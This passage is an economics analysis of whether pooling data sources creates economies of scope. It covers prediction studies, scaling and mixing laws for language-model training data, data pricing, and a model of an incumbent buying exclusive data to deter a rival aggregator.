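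A simulation with one million film ratings from the MovieLens dataset followed this second pattern. The columns were films, and the model predicted ratings it had not seen. As more films entered the training data, the improvement in predictions slowed and then accelerated, the reverse of the pattern that Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues describe. The number of ratings grew faster than the number of films, so the simulation did not fully separate scope from scale. However, the usual statistical rule for how much a larger sample helps could not explain the acceleration. A firm that can choose its next column has an advantage over the simulation because it can add the most informative columns first.

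### How far accuracy falls short of superadditivity

The Dutch study tests only whether accuracy rises as columns are added, so it does not establish Hocuk and colleagues' claim that pooled data are worth more than the sum of their parts. Even showing that the pooled data predict better than the best single source would require scores for the survey alone and the register alone. The regressions relate accuracy to the total share of columns, regardless of source.

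Suppose two firms each hold half the columns and each score 48. With an elasticity of 0.09, a merged firm would score 51.1, which meets the best-single standard. If customers paid $100,000 per point, each separate firm would earn $4.8 million and the merged firm $5.11 million, little more than half of the $9.6 million the two would earn in total without merging. When payment is proportional to the score, merging two equal halves meets the sum standard only if the elasticity is above 1, about eleven times the estimate.

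Customers may, however, pay only for improvement over what they can get for free. If free data already give them a score of 46, each half would earn $200,000 and the merged dataset $510,000, which is more than the sum of the halves. The merged dataset passes the sum standard once the free score exceeds about 44.9. The same accuracy figures can therefore meet or fail the standard, depending on how well customers could do without either firm.

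### Evidence from other kinds of data

Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found that two kinds of data reinforced each other in Yahoo!'s search engine. They measured the quality of results for a keyword by how often users clicked the first unpaid result. Quality rose with the number of users who had searched for the keyword, and it rose faster when Yahoo! had longer search histories for those users. In the later version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they warn that ignoring this interaction may lead researchers to underestimate the advantage of scale.

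Suppose 40% of users click the first result. If more users alone would raise this to 44%, longer histories alone to 42%, and both together to 50%, the joint gain would be ten points, more than the six-point sum of the separate gains. This kind of interaction is closer to the sum standard than anything in the Dutch study, although it concerns clicks, not money. But users and their histories are not two datasets that separate firms could own and then merge. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found no loss of accuracy when search engines responded to EU privacy rules by keeping shorter histories.

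Amazon's sales forecasts show that pooling can bring no benefit at all. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, varied the number of products and the number of weeks for which Amazon had data on each product. Theory suggested that the forecast error would shrink in line with

1/√(number of products) + 1/√(number of periods)

With 100 products and 100 weeks of data, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. Four times as many products would reduce this to 0.15. In practice, forecasts improved with a longer history of the same product, but pooling data from several product markets did not improve them. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues attribute this to weak complementarity between the markets. On that reading, the pooled data do not meet even the best-single standard. The formula also adds its two terms, so having more products does not make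 an additional week of data more useful. It therefore leaves out the kind of interaction that Schäfer and Sapi found.

Web browsing records fall between these cases. In *Returns to Data*, Ullrich, Hannane and colleagues predicted consumers' characteristics from the websites they visited. Adding users or websites brought diminishing returns, but adding demographic data improved the predictions considerably. To meet the best-single standard, the combined data would also have to predict better than demographic data alone. The contrast between adding websites and adding demographic data suggests that the number of columns is a poor guide to scope when many of them describe similar behavior.

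None of these studies applies the equal-amount standard, but Calzolari and colleagues do in simulations for an online appendix to their model of industrial data. The simulated factories want to sell good units and discard defective ones. Each unit has between two and four measurements, only one of which determines whether it is defective. The researchers drew between 10 and 300 records, divided them among up to four factories in every possible proportion, and repeated each case 100,000 times. For a fixed total number of records, errors fell as the split became more even with two factories, and tended to fall with four.

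This is the clearest support for economies of scope as a gain in effective data, but the set-up favors it. Each factory's units covered only 1/64 of the possible range of measurements, so a second factory almost always supplied information that the first lacked. In the simulations, widening the tables with measurements that had no bearing on defects increased the errors when the number of records was held fixed.

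The same appendix proves that factories using the pooled data earn at least as much in total as factories using only their own. This follows because data are nonrival, so every factory can use the whole pool, and each does no worse with it. Suppose each of two factories sells 60 good units with its own data and 70 with the pooled data. Total sales rise from 120 to 140, but the second total counts the pool twice because both factories use it. Although the result resembles the sum standard, it does not show that the pool would be worth more to a single user than the sum of its parts.

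In Guijarro and colleagues' formula for effective data, given earlier, a mixture is worth more than the same amount of data from one source whenever the parameter s is positive. They treat economies of scope as an assumption that empirical work has already validated, citing the Dutch study and the search study in particular. Neither study compares a mixture with the same amount of data from one source, so neither provides a value for s.

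### From accuracy to money

A prediction's accuracy has monetary value only when someone uses the prediction to make a decision. Suppose 1,000 patients need early treatment. Treating each one that a model finds saves $3,000, and checking each patient it flags costs $1,500. A model with 60% precision and 50% recall finds 500 of these patients and flags 833 people, for a net gain of $250,000. A model with 50% precision and 60% recall finds 600 but flags 1,200, for a net gain of zero. Both models have an F1 score of 54.5%. An investigator therefore needs to know precision and recall separately, along with the cost of each kind of mistake.

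How much of the gain the aggregator can collect depends on what its customers could get from a rival, from public data or from their own records. The aggregator must then subtract the cost of obtaining, cleaning and joining the additional data. If it earns $10 million a year and its revenue rises in proportion to its F1 score, doubling its columns brings in another $650,000 a year. Doubling them loses money if the new columns cost more than that each year.

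Experiments can directly measure some of the effects of adding data. In *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2023) worked with a Chinese technology company to vary its access to data from a leading search engine, and measured how often users clicked the company's search suggestions. Clicks are more closely related to revenue than accuracy scores are, but the company still has to know how much each click earns to estimate what the data is worth.

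*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* uses an experiment to measure how much advertisers benefit from offsite data, which record what people do on other companies' websites and apps. The median cost of gaining one additional customer was $43.88 with these data, and would rise to $60.19 if Meta lost the data, assuming the median loss of effectiveness.

That amount is what offsite data add to the data Meta already has. Applying the sum standard would also require knowing the value of the offsite data without Meta's own data, which the experiment does not measure. The $16,310 is the advertiser's saving, not Meta's profit. Meta's gain depends on how much of that saving it can recover through its advertising prices and on how much it spends to collect and process the data.

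## Testing whether mixing sources improves AI training

The scope of a language model's training data is the range of its sources, such as web pages, code, books, different languages and demonstrations by experts. The amount of data is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual measure of quality is the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token in text it was not trained on.

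To separate scope from scale, an investigator keeps the number of training tokens fixed, so that each token from source B replaces one from source A. Suppose a model trained on 100 billion tokens of French has a loss of 2.50 on new French text. If replacing 20 billion of those tokens with English lowers the loss to 2.45, the mixture meets the equal-amount standard, and there are economies of scope for French. If the loss rises to 2.55, there are none, but the English may still have helped. To find out, the investigator trains another model on the remaining 80 billion French tokens alone. If that model's loss is 2.60, the English helped, though less than the same amount of French would have. If it is 2.52, the English did harm, an effect researchers call interference.

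### Predicting loss from the mixture

Training a full-size model on every possible mixture would cost too much. Researchers instead train small models on a selection of mixtures and fit a formula, or mixing law, to the results. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, use this one:

loss = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + P/N^α + Q/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E stays constant. Only the second term depends on the mixture. In that term, h₁ is the share of tokens from source 1, C₁ measures how useful that source is for the text the model has to predict, and γ₁ controls how quickly its usefulness declines. The researchers fit all the constants separately for each kind of text.

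The exponents γ determine whether mixing helps. Suppose the model has to predict text like source A's, and C is 1 for A and 0.2 for B. With A alone, the second term is 1. If both exponents are 1, giving B a 4% share raises the term to 1.03. If both are 0.5, the same share lowers it to 0.98, because B's first few tokens reduce the term more than A's last few. An equal split with the same exponents would raise it to 1.18. The law cannot represent sources that make each other more useful, because as long as every C is positive, a larger contribution from one source makes the others matter less.

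In their main test on text, Shukor and colleagues used seven sources, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia. They fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 60 mixtures at each size, and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 billion parameters. The average error ranged from 0.31% for one set of web pages to 4.45% for Wikipedia. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. The model trained on a mixture chosen to suit a small, high-quality dataset scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model trained on equal shares scored 30%, and the one trained on the standard shares scored 25%, no better than guessing.

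These results show that the shares matter, but not that a mixture beats the best single source. When the researchers used their fitted laws to find the best mixture for predicting one source's text, it typically consisted almost entirely of that source. This is only weak evidence against economies of scope at the equal-amount standard, because the researchers gave every source at least 10% of each training mixture. With seven sources, none could exceed 40%, so a prediction for a share near 100% goes far beyond the data. An investigator should therefore include some runs on source A alone.

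### When the wanted source is scarce

The law also assumes that each source supplies unlimited fresh tokens. If A is a small archive, the alternative to adding B is to train on A repeatedly. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this choice in more than 2,000 runs that combined a scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with abundant general text. Earlier work on single sources had found that about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as fresh data. In mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15 to 20.

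Suppose, for example, that a model has to write German, that a fresh German token is worth four fresh English ones, and that each pass through the German text is worth 10% less than the last. By the fifteenth pass, a German token is worth less than a quarter of its original value, so a fresh English token helps more. A mixture of German and English then trains the model better than the same number of tokens from the German archive alone, though not better than fresh German text would.

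In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from mixing in about 1,000 runs with 200 million tokens of Arabic. They calculated how much Arabic a model trained only on Arabic would need to match one that also had English, which is a direct estimate of effective data. The last two columns of the table compare models with the same training settings. The test uses science questions that the researchers machine-translated into Arabic.

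| Model size (parameters) | Reduction in Arabic loss from adding English | Effective Arabic data, judged by loss | Effective Arabic data, judged by test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | None | No gain | No gain |
| 380 million | 5.7% | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 600 million | 8.7% | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.43 billion | 12.9% | 3.2 times | 8.1 times |

Adding English text did not help the smallest model because it could learn from the Arabic text without overfitting, which is memorizing the training text at the expense of performance on new text. Larger models overfit sooner and gained more from the English. Test scores rose more than the improvement in loss would predict, and Jeha and colleagues suggest this is because the English text supplied facts missing from the small Arabic corpus.

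The multiples come from a fitted line, and those based on loss look slightly high. At the two larger model sizes, training on 500 million Arabic tokens alone, 2.5 times the original amount, already gave a lower loss than the best mixture. The gain also required a lot of English, since the mixture with the lowest loss at the largest size had nine English tokens for every Arabic one. English was therefore a poor substitute for new Arabic text, but still useful to a developer who could buy no more of it.

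### Transfer between languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on multilingual data. To measure how much one language helps another, they took the loss that a model reached after 42 billion tokens of a single language. They then counted the tokens that a model trained half on that language and half on another needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens needed with two languages / tokens needed with one)

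If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the language of interest, so the second language made no difference and the score is zero. A negative score means that the second language interfered, and a positive score means that it helped. But the mixture meets the equal-amount standard only if the score is above 1, which means that the model needs fewer than 42 billion tokens in total.

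The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not. On the formula's scale, the bilingual model would need about 94 billion tokens in the first case and 100 billion in the second. Half of those would be in the language of interest, so the model would have to train on 47 billion or 50 billion tokens of that language instead of 42 billion. These token counts are approximate because the study normalizes the scores it plots. The study also measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

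Some closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Across all pairs, however, the score in one direction was only weakly correlated with the score in the other (−0.11). A combined dataset may therefore be worth more to a customer building a model for one of its languages than to a customer interested in the other.

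The same study finds that training one model on many languages saves data. According to its fitted law, a developer that wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them needs 2.74 times as many tokens and a model 1.4 times as large. Four separate models, each covering as many languages as the original, would need four times as many tokens, so the single model uses about 32% less data. It needs only about 4% less computing for training, which depends on model size multiplied by tokens, and its larger size makes it more expensive to run.

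The pair experiments did not use a larger model when a language was added, which may explain why their average was negative despite the saving. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) theorize that model size matters because, although different sources teach many of the same basic skills, their specialized skills compete for a model's limited capacity. Suppose a model can learn 100 skills, and sources A and B teach the same 20 basic skills. Trained on A alone, the model learns those 20 and 80 of A's specialized skills. Trained on an even mixture, it might learn those 20 basic skills and 40 specialized skills from each source. A model with twice the capacity could learn 90 specialized skills from each.

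Longpre and colleagues likewise found that the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so their figures for interference may be too high for much larger models.

### Code and other abilities

Code provides better evidence of economies of scope where ordinary text is plentiful. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, finds that code improves reasoning in ordinary language and works best at 15–25% of the training data. If so, replacing some ordinary text with code improves performance on ordinary text, which meets the equal-amount standard. Above that range, additional code displaces text that would have helped more.

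The benefit does not extend to every ability. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models with 1 billion parameters did worse on two tests of physical common sense as the share of code rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. Their scores on a test of social reasoning tended to rise (0.51). These correlations do not show how many points the scores changed. Because code replaced other data, they also cannot show whether the lower scores came from adding code or from removing the other data.

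Testing for superadditivity means looking for a gain that appears only when both sources are present. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) does this with 52 openly available models, eight kinds of training data and 11 benchmarks. In its scaling law, a pair of sources can add "bonus tokens" to a model's effective data, but only if both are present. The largest positive interactions were between code and science and between code and mathematics. Mathematics and books interfered with each other.

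The evidence for these pair effects is thin. Adding them to the law raised the median share of variation it explained in models left out of the fit from 90.6% to only 91.2%. The researchers also tested their predictions by training new models, but they chose the mixtures using a version of the law without pair effects. On a coding benchmark, models trained on the predicted best mixtures had losses 12% and 17% lower than models trained on equal shares, at the two sizes tested. On an instruction-following benchmark, the smaller model did 4.3% worse with the predicted best mixture than with equal shares. This evidence alone does not justify paying extra for a bundle of code and mathematics.

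Small effects can also be hard to detect. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the training mixture and found that 14 of 27 tasks responded detectably to their own training data. Since the other 13 did not, a similar experiment could easily miss a benefit from a different source. For models meant to write code, the study recommends keeping the most closely related source dominant and limiting the share of synthetic data.

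### Who captures the gain

A dataset's value to a developer depends on what data the developer already has. The Arabic archive was worth more to a developer that already had plenty of English data than to one that didn't. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which draws partly on interviews, argues that buyers who already have a lot of data will pay little for more of the same kind. Another 10,000 routine cases may add almost nothing, while a source of rare cases can still be valuable. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) includes this effect in a pricing model, where the most a buyer will pay depends on how much the dataset adds to what the buyer has already bought and on how much of the buyer's budget is left.

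An aggregator does not necessarily earn the gain from mixing, though this is an inference from the experiments and was not tested in them. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from a model trained on its present corpus, $104 million if it added dataset A, $103 million if it added dataset B, and $110 million if it added both. Together the datasets add $10 million, $3 million more than the sum of their separate contributions. The developer combines them when it trains the model, so it gets the additional $3 million whether it buys both from one aggregator or each from a different firm. A competitor that sells only A is at no disadvantage in quality, provided the developer can get B elsewhere. The gain gives an aggregator an advantage only if it can combine the data better or more cheaply than the developer can.

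Owning both datasets may still help the aggregator in negotiations. Once the developer has B, adding A is worth $7 million, and once it has A, adding B is worth $6 million. Two separate sellers that each demanded the full amount would ask for $13 million in total for data worth $10 million, and the sale could fail. A single seller has no reason to ask for more than $10 million. If the aggregator is the only source of B and refuses to sell it separately, a developer that buys A from the challenger cannot get B, and A alone is worth only $4 million to it. The challenger's disadvantage then comes from the aggregator's control of B, not from any skill in mixing.

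The published evidence suggests that large developers can do the mixing themselves. Shukor and colleagues needed only about 10 training mixtures to fit their law well for three or four sources, and about 20 for six or eight. Their main set of small text models covered far more mixtures than that and took about four times as much computing as one of their 7-billion-parameter models. The same tests would be a smaller share of the total computing for a developer planning a much larger model.

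Developers may be able to compare datasets before buying them. Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* that ranks datasets from small samples when a developer is adapting an existing model to a particular task. From each sample, the developer calculates the direction in which training on that dataset would change the model. The method gives higher values to datasets that would improve the model at the task, and lower values to datasets that repeat each other. A dataset that would make the model worse can receive a negative value.

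The paper's numerical example can be read as a choice of data for a model that should improve equally at algebra and geometry. Two identical datasets each improve algebra by 1 and geometry by 0.1, and a third improves only geometry, by 1. If each dataset is judged separately, the identical ones score 1.1 each and the third scores 1, so a buyer with money for two would buy both identical datasets. The best combination is actually one of the identical pair plus the third. According to the paper's error bound, halving the possible error in the scores requires samples four times as large. The bound is also weakest when datasets resemble each other, which is when a buyer most needs to detect repetition.

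An aggregator that wants to sell a ready-made mixture also has the problem that the best shares differ between customers. In the Arabic experiments, the share of Arabic that gave the lowest loss fell from 33% in a model with 380 million parameters to 10% in one with 1.43 billion. Using 50 million tokens of German, Sedova and colleagues similarly found that the best share fell from 9.5% for their smallest model to 1.9% for one about five times as large. The developer knows its model's size and purpose and the rest of its corpus, while the seller may know none of these.

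However, the law set out above gives the same best mixture for a model of any size, and in tests with text and images it did about as well as a more complicated law in which the best mixture changes with size. An aggregator could therefore sell one recipe to many customers if they had the same purpose and none of the sources was scarce. It might also serve small developers that cannot afford test runs, or combine sources whose owners will not release the raw data to each customer. It would still have cost advantages in cleaning data and clearing rights, but those come from shared work before training rather than from a better mixture.

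Economies of scope could instead favor one developer over another, since a developer with a large general corpus benefits more from a scarce dataset than one without. This advantage is unlikely to keep a challenger out if the general corpus is web text that anyone can collect, but it could if the benefit comes from combining the scarce dataset with a large private archive.

None of these studies compares an aggregator's mixture with one its customer made from the same sources. An investigator could ask a developer to train two small models on the same number of tokens, one using the aggregator's mixture and the other using the developer's own. Suppose the aggregator's mixture is worth $200,000 more to the developer and saves it $100,000 in test runs. The aggregator's mixing is then worth at most $300,000 to that developer, even if combining the sources adds $3 million to the model's value.

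## Working out when an incumbent will block a challenger

An aggregator with economies of scope has a better or cheaper product, but it must still decide whether blocking a rival is worth the money. Guijarro and colleagues (revised April 2026) model this decision for an incumbent with one exclusive data source and one that a challenger could also use.

### The order of moves and the profits

The incumbent first decides how much exclusive data to buy. The challenger sees this purchase and decides whether to pay the cost of entry. If it enters, both aggregators then choose at the same time how much to buy from the shared producer. If it stays out, the incumbent is that producer's only customer.

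Let d₀ be the amount of exclusive data, d₁ the amount that the incumbent buys from the shared producer, and d₂ the amount that the challenger buys there. As in the earlier cost example, the price of shared data rises with total purchases and equals 2c(d₁ + d₂). Exclusive data costs 2c₀d₀ per unit. The two profits are

incumbent's profit = V(E) − 2c(d₁ + d₂)d₁ − 2c₀d₀²

challenger's profit = V(d₂) − 2c(d₁ + d₂)d₂ − F

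F is the entry cost and V is the revenue an aggregator earns from its data. E is the incumbent's effective data, which depends on d₀, d₁ and the strength of the economies of scope, s. The challenger has only one source, so its effective data is the data it buys.

Revenue follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat, steepens, and then flattens again as it approaches a maximum. With the maximum set at 1 and a steepness (k) of 3, it is

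V(d) = 1/(1 + 19e^(−3d))

The curve is steepest at 0.98 units of data, where revenue reaches half its maximum. Each additional record adds more revenue than the last up to that point (increasing returns to scale) and less beyond it.

The number 19 makes revenue 0.05 when an aggregator has no data. That is more than any entry cost in the paper, so under the printed equations a challenger could enter, buy nothing and still make a profit, and no incumbent could deter it. But the paper reports deterrence, so its numerical results probably use a version of the revenue function that it does not print. The figures below are recalculated rather than taken from the paper. They subtract 0.05 from revenue, so that an aggregator with no data earns nothing, and use the corrected formula for effective data.

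### Solving the model backwards

To find out what the incumbent will do first, one has to start with what happens last. Suppose the challenger has entered. It buys shared data until another record would cost as much as it earns, counting the higher price it would then pay for all its other records. Writing V′ for the revenue from one more unit of effective data, its best purchase satisfies

V′(d₂) = 2c(d₁ + 2d₂)

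The incumbent does the same calculation, but one more shared record may add more than one record's worth of effective data. If it adds E₁, the incumbent's best purchase satisfies

V′(E) × E₁ = 2c(2d₁ + d₂)

Solving the two equations together gives both purchases for any given amount of exclusive data. The challenger and the incumbent can each work these out in advance. The challenger enters only if its revenue would cover its payments for data and the entry cost. The incumbent compares the best profit it can make while letting the challenger in with the best it can make while keeping it out, and chooses the amount of exclusive data that gives the higher profit.

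When an incumbent buys exclusive data, each shared record becomes more valuable to it, so it buys more of them and drives up their price, which harms the challenger. Economists call this the strategic effect of the exclusive purchase. The purchase does not harm the challenger directly, because the challenger could not have bought the exclusive data.

Economies of scope can make a shared record more valuable to the incumbent, because the record complements the incumbent's exclusive data. The record can also become more valuable without economies of scope. On the steepening part of the revenue curve, any additional data makes the next record worth more, even if all the data is of the same kind.

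### Top dogs, puppy dogs, fat cats and the lean and hungry

The exclusive purchase is one example of an investment by an incumbent that a challenger can see before deciding what to do. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) named the ways an incumbent can use such an investment. *Entry and Deterrence* (Bokhari, 2021), a set of lectures for competition regulators, sorts them by whether more investment lowers or raises the challenger's profit.

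| Incumbent's aim | If investment lowers the challenger's profit | If investment raises the challenger's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Deter | Top dog: invest more | Lean and hungry: invest less |
| Accommodate, where choices are strategic substitutes | Top dog: invest more | Lean and hungry: invest less |
| Accommodate, where choices are strategic complements | Puppy dog: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |

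An incumbent invests "more" or "less" relative to what it would invest if the challenger could not see the investment. Choices are strategic substitutes when one firm acting aggressively makes the other want to hold back, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to be aggressive too. Firms that compete on price usually have strategic complements, because a price cut by one tends to provoke a price cut by the other. But Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) warn in *Multimarket Oligopoly* that either kind can arise whether firms compete on price or on quantity, so an investigator has to check how the rivals respond.

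A shop that can't prevent a competitor from opening might play the puppy dog by moving away from the center of town, which gives both shops less reason to cut prices. Bokhari's example of a fat cat is a drug company whose exclusive right to sell a product is about to end. Advertising that informs patients about the treatment expands the market for every seller. If rivals are certain to arrive, the company may advertise more, because a rival with plenty of customers has less reason to cut its price. If it hopes to keep them out, it should be lean and hungry and advertise less. According to Rasmusen (2001), the bottom row of the table of strategies in the 1984 article has a misprinted A in place of D.

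In Guijarro and colleagues' model, more exclusive data lowers the challenger's profit, and the choices of shared data are strategic substitutes, because each record that one aggregator buys makes further records more expensive for the other. The incumbent is therefore a "top dog", which buys extra exclusive data whether it wants to deter the challenger or only to limit the competition. In one of the cases calculated below, an incumbent that accommodates the challenger buys about 12% more exclusive data than it would if the challenger couldn't see the purchase.

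Some evidence of such behavior comes from airlines. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008) studied how US airlines reacted when Southwest began flying from both ends of a route but not yet between them, which made it likely to enter that route soon. They found that incumbents cut fares in advance but did not change capacity. *Network effects and incumbent response to entry threats* (2025), which repeats the study with newer data, finds large increases in capacity both before and after entry. The increases begin six quarters before the threat appears, so incumbents might be responding to a rival they expect, but growing demand on a route could also explain both the added seats and the new airline's entry.

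### How much exclusive data keeps the challenger out

Suppose that one unit of revenue is $1 billion, one unit of data is a billion records, and c is 2/3, as in the paper. The table shows what happens after the challenger enters if the incumbent has bought 50 million or 100 million exclusive records. The challenger's profit is shown before subtracting the entry cost.

| | No economies of scope (s = 0), 50 million exclusive records | s = 0, 100 million | With economies of scope (s = 1), 50 million | s = 1, 100 million |
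|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's shared records | 55.6 million | 75.1 million | 59.5 million | 85.2 million |
| Challenger's records | 30.1 million | 18.6 million | 27.9 million | 12.7 million |
| Price per shared record | 11.4 cents | 12.5 cents | 11.6 cents | 13.1 cents |
| Challenger's profit | $1.03 million | $0.39 million | $0.88 million | $0.18 million |

Suppose entry costs $500,000, which is 0.0005 in the model's units. The challenger enters if the incumbent has 50 million exclusive records and stays out if it has 100 million, with or without economies of scope. Doubling the exclusive data cuts the challenger's profit by 62% without economies of scope and by 79% when s is 1.

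At 50 million exclusive records and s = 1, about 85% of the increase in a shared record's value to the incumbent comes from increasing returns to scale, which steepen the revenue curve, and only about 15% comes directly from the two sources complementing each other. An investigator who saw an incumbent stockpile exclusive data before a rival's entry therefore could not treat that alone as evidence of economies of scope.

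Scope still affects how many exclusive records the incumbent has to buy to keep the challenger out. It needs about 90 million when s is 0 but only about 74 million when s is 1. These thresholds don't depend on the price of the exclusive data, because the incumbent has already paid it when the challenger decides whether to enter.

### When letting the challenger in pays better

An incumbent that can deter a challenger may not profit from doing so, because it has to buy more exclusive data than it would otherwise want, at a rising price. The next table compares the incumbent's profits from deterring and accommodating the challenger when c₀ is 5/6, which makes exclusive data somewhat more expensive to produce than shared data.

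| Entry cost | s | Exclusive records bought if no one could enter | Exclusive records needed to deter | Profit if it deters | Profit if it accommodates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0 | 62 million | 90 million | $8.6 million | $7.1 million |
| $500,000 | 1 | 66 million | 74 million | $10.1 million | $7.9 million |
| $200,000 | 0 | 62 million | 120 million | $5.1 million | $7.1 million |
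| $200,000 | 1 | 66 million | 98 million | $8.8 million | $7.9 million |

At the higher entry cost, the incumbent blocks the challenger with or without economies of scope. At the lower entry cost, it does so only with them. Without economies of scope, blocking would require the incumbent to buy nearly twice as much exclusive data as it wants, and it earns $2 million more by letting the challenger in. Economies of scope reduce the number of records needed to block entry and make each of those records worth more, so the incumbent earns about $0.9 million more by blocking.

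Cheaper exclusive data also favors the incumbent. Suppose c₀ falls to 2/3 and entry costs $500,000. Without economies of scope, an incumbent facing no threat of entry would buy 82 million exclusive records. It needs 90 million to deter entry, so it buys 8 million more. With economies of scope at s = 1, it would buy about 90 million even if no one could enter, well above the 74 million it needs, so entry is blockaded.

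The paper's results follow this pattern. At the lowest of its three entry costs, the incumbent blockades entry when c₀ is 1/2, deters it when c₀ is 2/3, and accommodates the challenger when c₀ is 5/6 or 1. Guijarro and colleagues also vary s from 0 to 4 and find that stronger economies of scope have much the same effect as cheaper exclusive data. A lower entry cost makes accommodation more attractive throughout.

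The entry cost has a similar effect outside data markets. In Bokhari's textbook example, an incumbent invests in capacity before its rival does, and each firm earns its own capacity multiplied by 1 minus the two firms' total capacity. The incumbent accommodates the rival when the entry cost is below about 0.005 and deters it when the cost is between about 0.005 and 1/16 (0.0625). Above 1/16, the incumbent does not need to act to keep the rival out. An entry cost that is small compared with the incumbent's profit can therefore make deterrence worthwhile. In the last row of the table above, an entry cost of $200,000 was enough for an incumbent that earned $8.8 million.

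Deterrence shows up in the incumbent's purchases, though comparing a record's price with its revenue may not reveal it. In that last row, the final exclusive record costs about 16 cents and brings in about 25 cents of revenue, so the purchase looks profitable. But buying it also raises the price of the other 98 million records, which brings its full cost to about 33 cents. The incumbent loses 8 cents on that record and recovers the money only because the challenger stays out.

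*Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (Salop 2005) distinguishes two reasons for buying more of an input than a firm needs. In predatory overbuying, the firm wants to drive out competing buyers so that it can later pay suppliers less, while in overbuying to raise rivals' costs, it wants to charge its own customers more. Salop argues that plaintiffs should have to prove below-cost pricing only in cases of predatory overbuying. The incumbent in the model is closer to that kind because it benefits only as a buyer of data, and its purchase at 16 cents would pass the simplest version of a cost test.

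Salop also explains why an incumbent can tolerate a price rise that its rival can't. In his example, an aluminum company mines half of the bauxite it needs, so when the market price of bauxite goes up, its costs rise by only half as much as those of a rival that buys all of its bauxite. An exclusive source of data protects an aggregator in the same way, as long as the source's price doesn't rise along with the price of shared data.

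### Where the mechanism weakens or reverses

In the model, the challenger's costs rise because a record sold to one aggregator is no longer available to the other. This is true of experts' time, but the owner of a finished archive can supply it to both aggregators. When the incumbent buys more archives, the challenger can still buy the same ones, so the strategic effect disappears unless the price rises for some other reason.

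The two aggregators also do not compete for customers. Each one's revenue depends only on its own data, as it might if one sold medical predictions and the other sold weather forecasts. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) describes the more common situation, in which firms with the same customers win market share according to their relative performance. Better data for the incumbent would then directly reduce the challenger's revenue as well as raise its costs, so the incumbent would need less exclusive data to deter the challenger than the tables show.

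Competition for customers could also reverse the incumbent's strategy once it has decided to accommodate the challenger. If the two firms sell similar products and compete on price, their choices might be strategic complements, meaning that a price cut by one leads the other to cut its price too. An incumbent with a very large stock of data might then be tempted into a price war that hurts both firms. It would do better with what economists call a "puppy dog" strategy, buying less exclusive data than it would if the challenger couldn't see the purchase.

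*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies a market in which an incumbent AI developer and an entrant compete for a customer, a company that builds a product on one of their models. The incumbent can keep the entrant out in two ways. Sometimes entry would be unprofitable even if the incumbent charged a high fee, so it charges one. In other cases it has to commit to a low fee in advance. The customer faces only one supplier either way, but in the second case it pays less because of the threat of entry. As in the data model, the outcome depends heavily on the entry cost. If that cost is low enough, the incumbent can't deter entry while charging the high fee, however closed it keeps its model.

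The most fragile assumption is the shape of the revenue curve. In the tables, the incumbent earns less than a tenth of the maximum revenue, which puts it low on the steepening part of the curve. If it were on the flattening part and there were no economies of scope, more exclusive data would make shared data less valuable to it. It would buy less shared data, the price would fall, and the challenger would benefit. Economies of scope delay this reversal only a little. With s at 1 and equal amounts of data from the two sources, it happens when revenue reaches about 54% of its maximum instead of 50%.

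Suppose s is 0 and an incumbent has collected 2 billion exclusive records as a by-product of another business. It already earns close to the maximum, so it buys only about 20 million shared records. A challenger would earn $2.9 million before its entry cost, almost three times as much as it would against an incumbent with 50 million exclusive records. The larger archive therefore does not deter the challenger through the incumbent's purchases of shared records. To deter entry at the margin, the incumbent would have to hold less exclusive data, which would give it more reason to buy shared records.

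The evidence on prediction offers limited support for a long stretch of increasing returns, since most of the studies described earlier found that returns diminish. The main theoretical exception is when correlations between columns average zero, a case Schaefer (2025) analyzes in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?* He also finds that learning is faster when those correlations vary more widely. But his result is about adding columns, whereas the logistic curve in the model describes the effect of increasing the amount of data. An S-shape is plausible for a product that customers won't buy until it reaches some minimum quality. An investigator would have to establish that the incumbent is still on the steep part of the curve.

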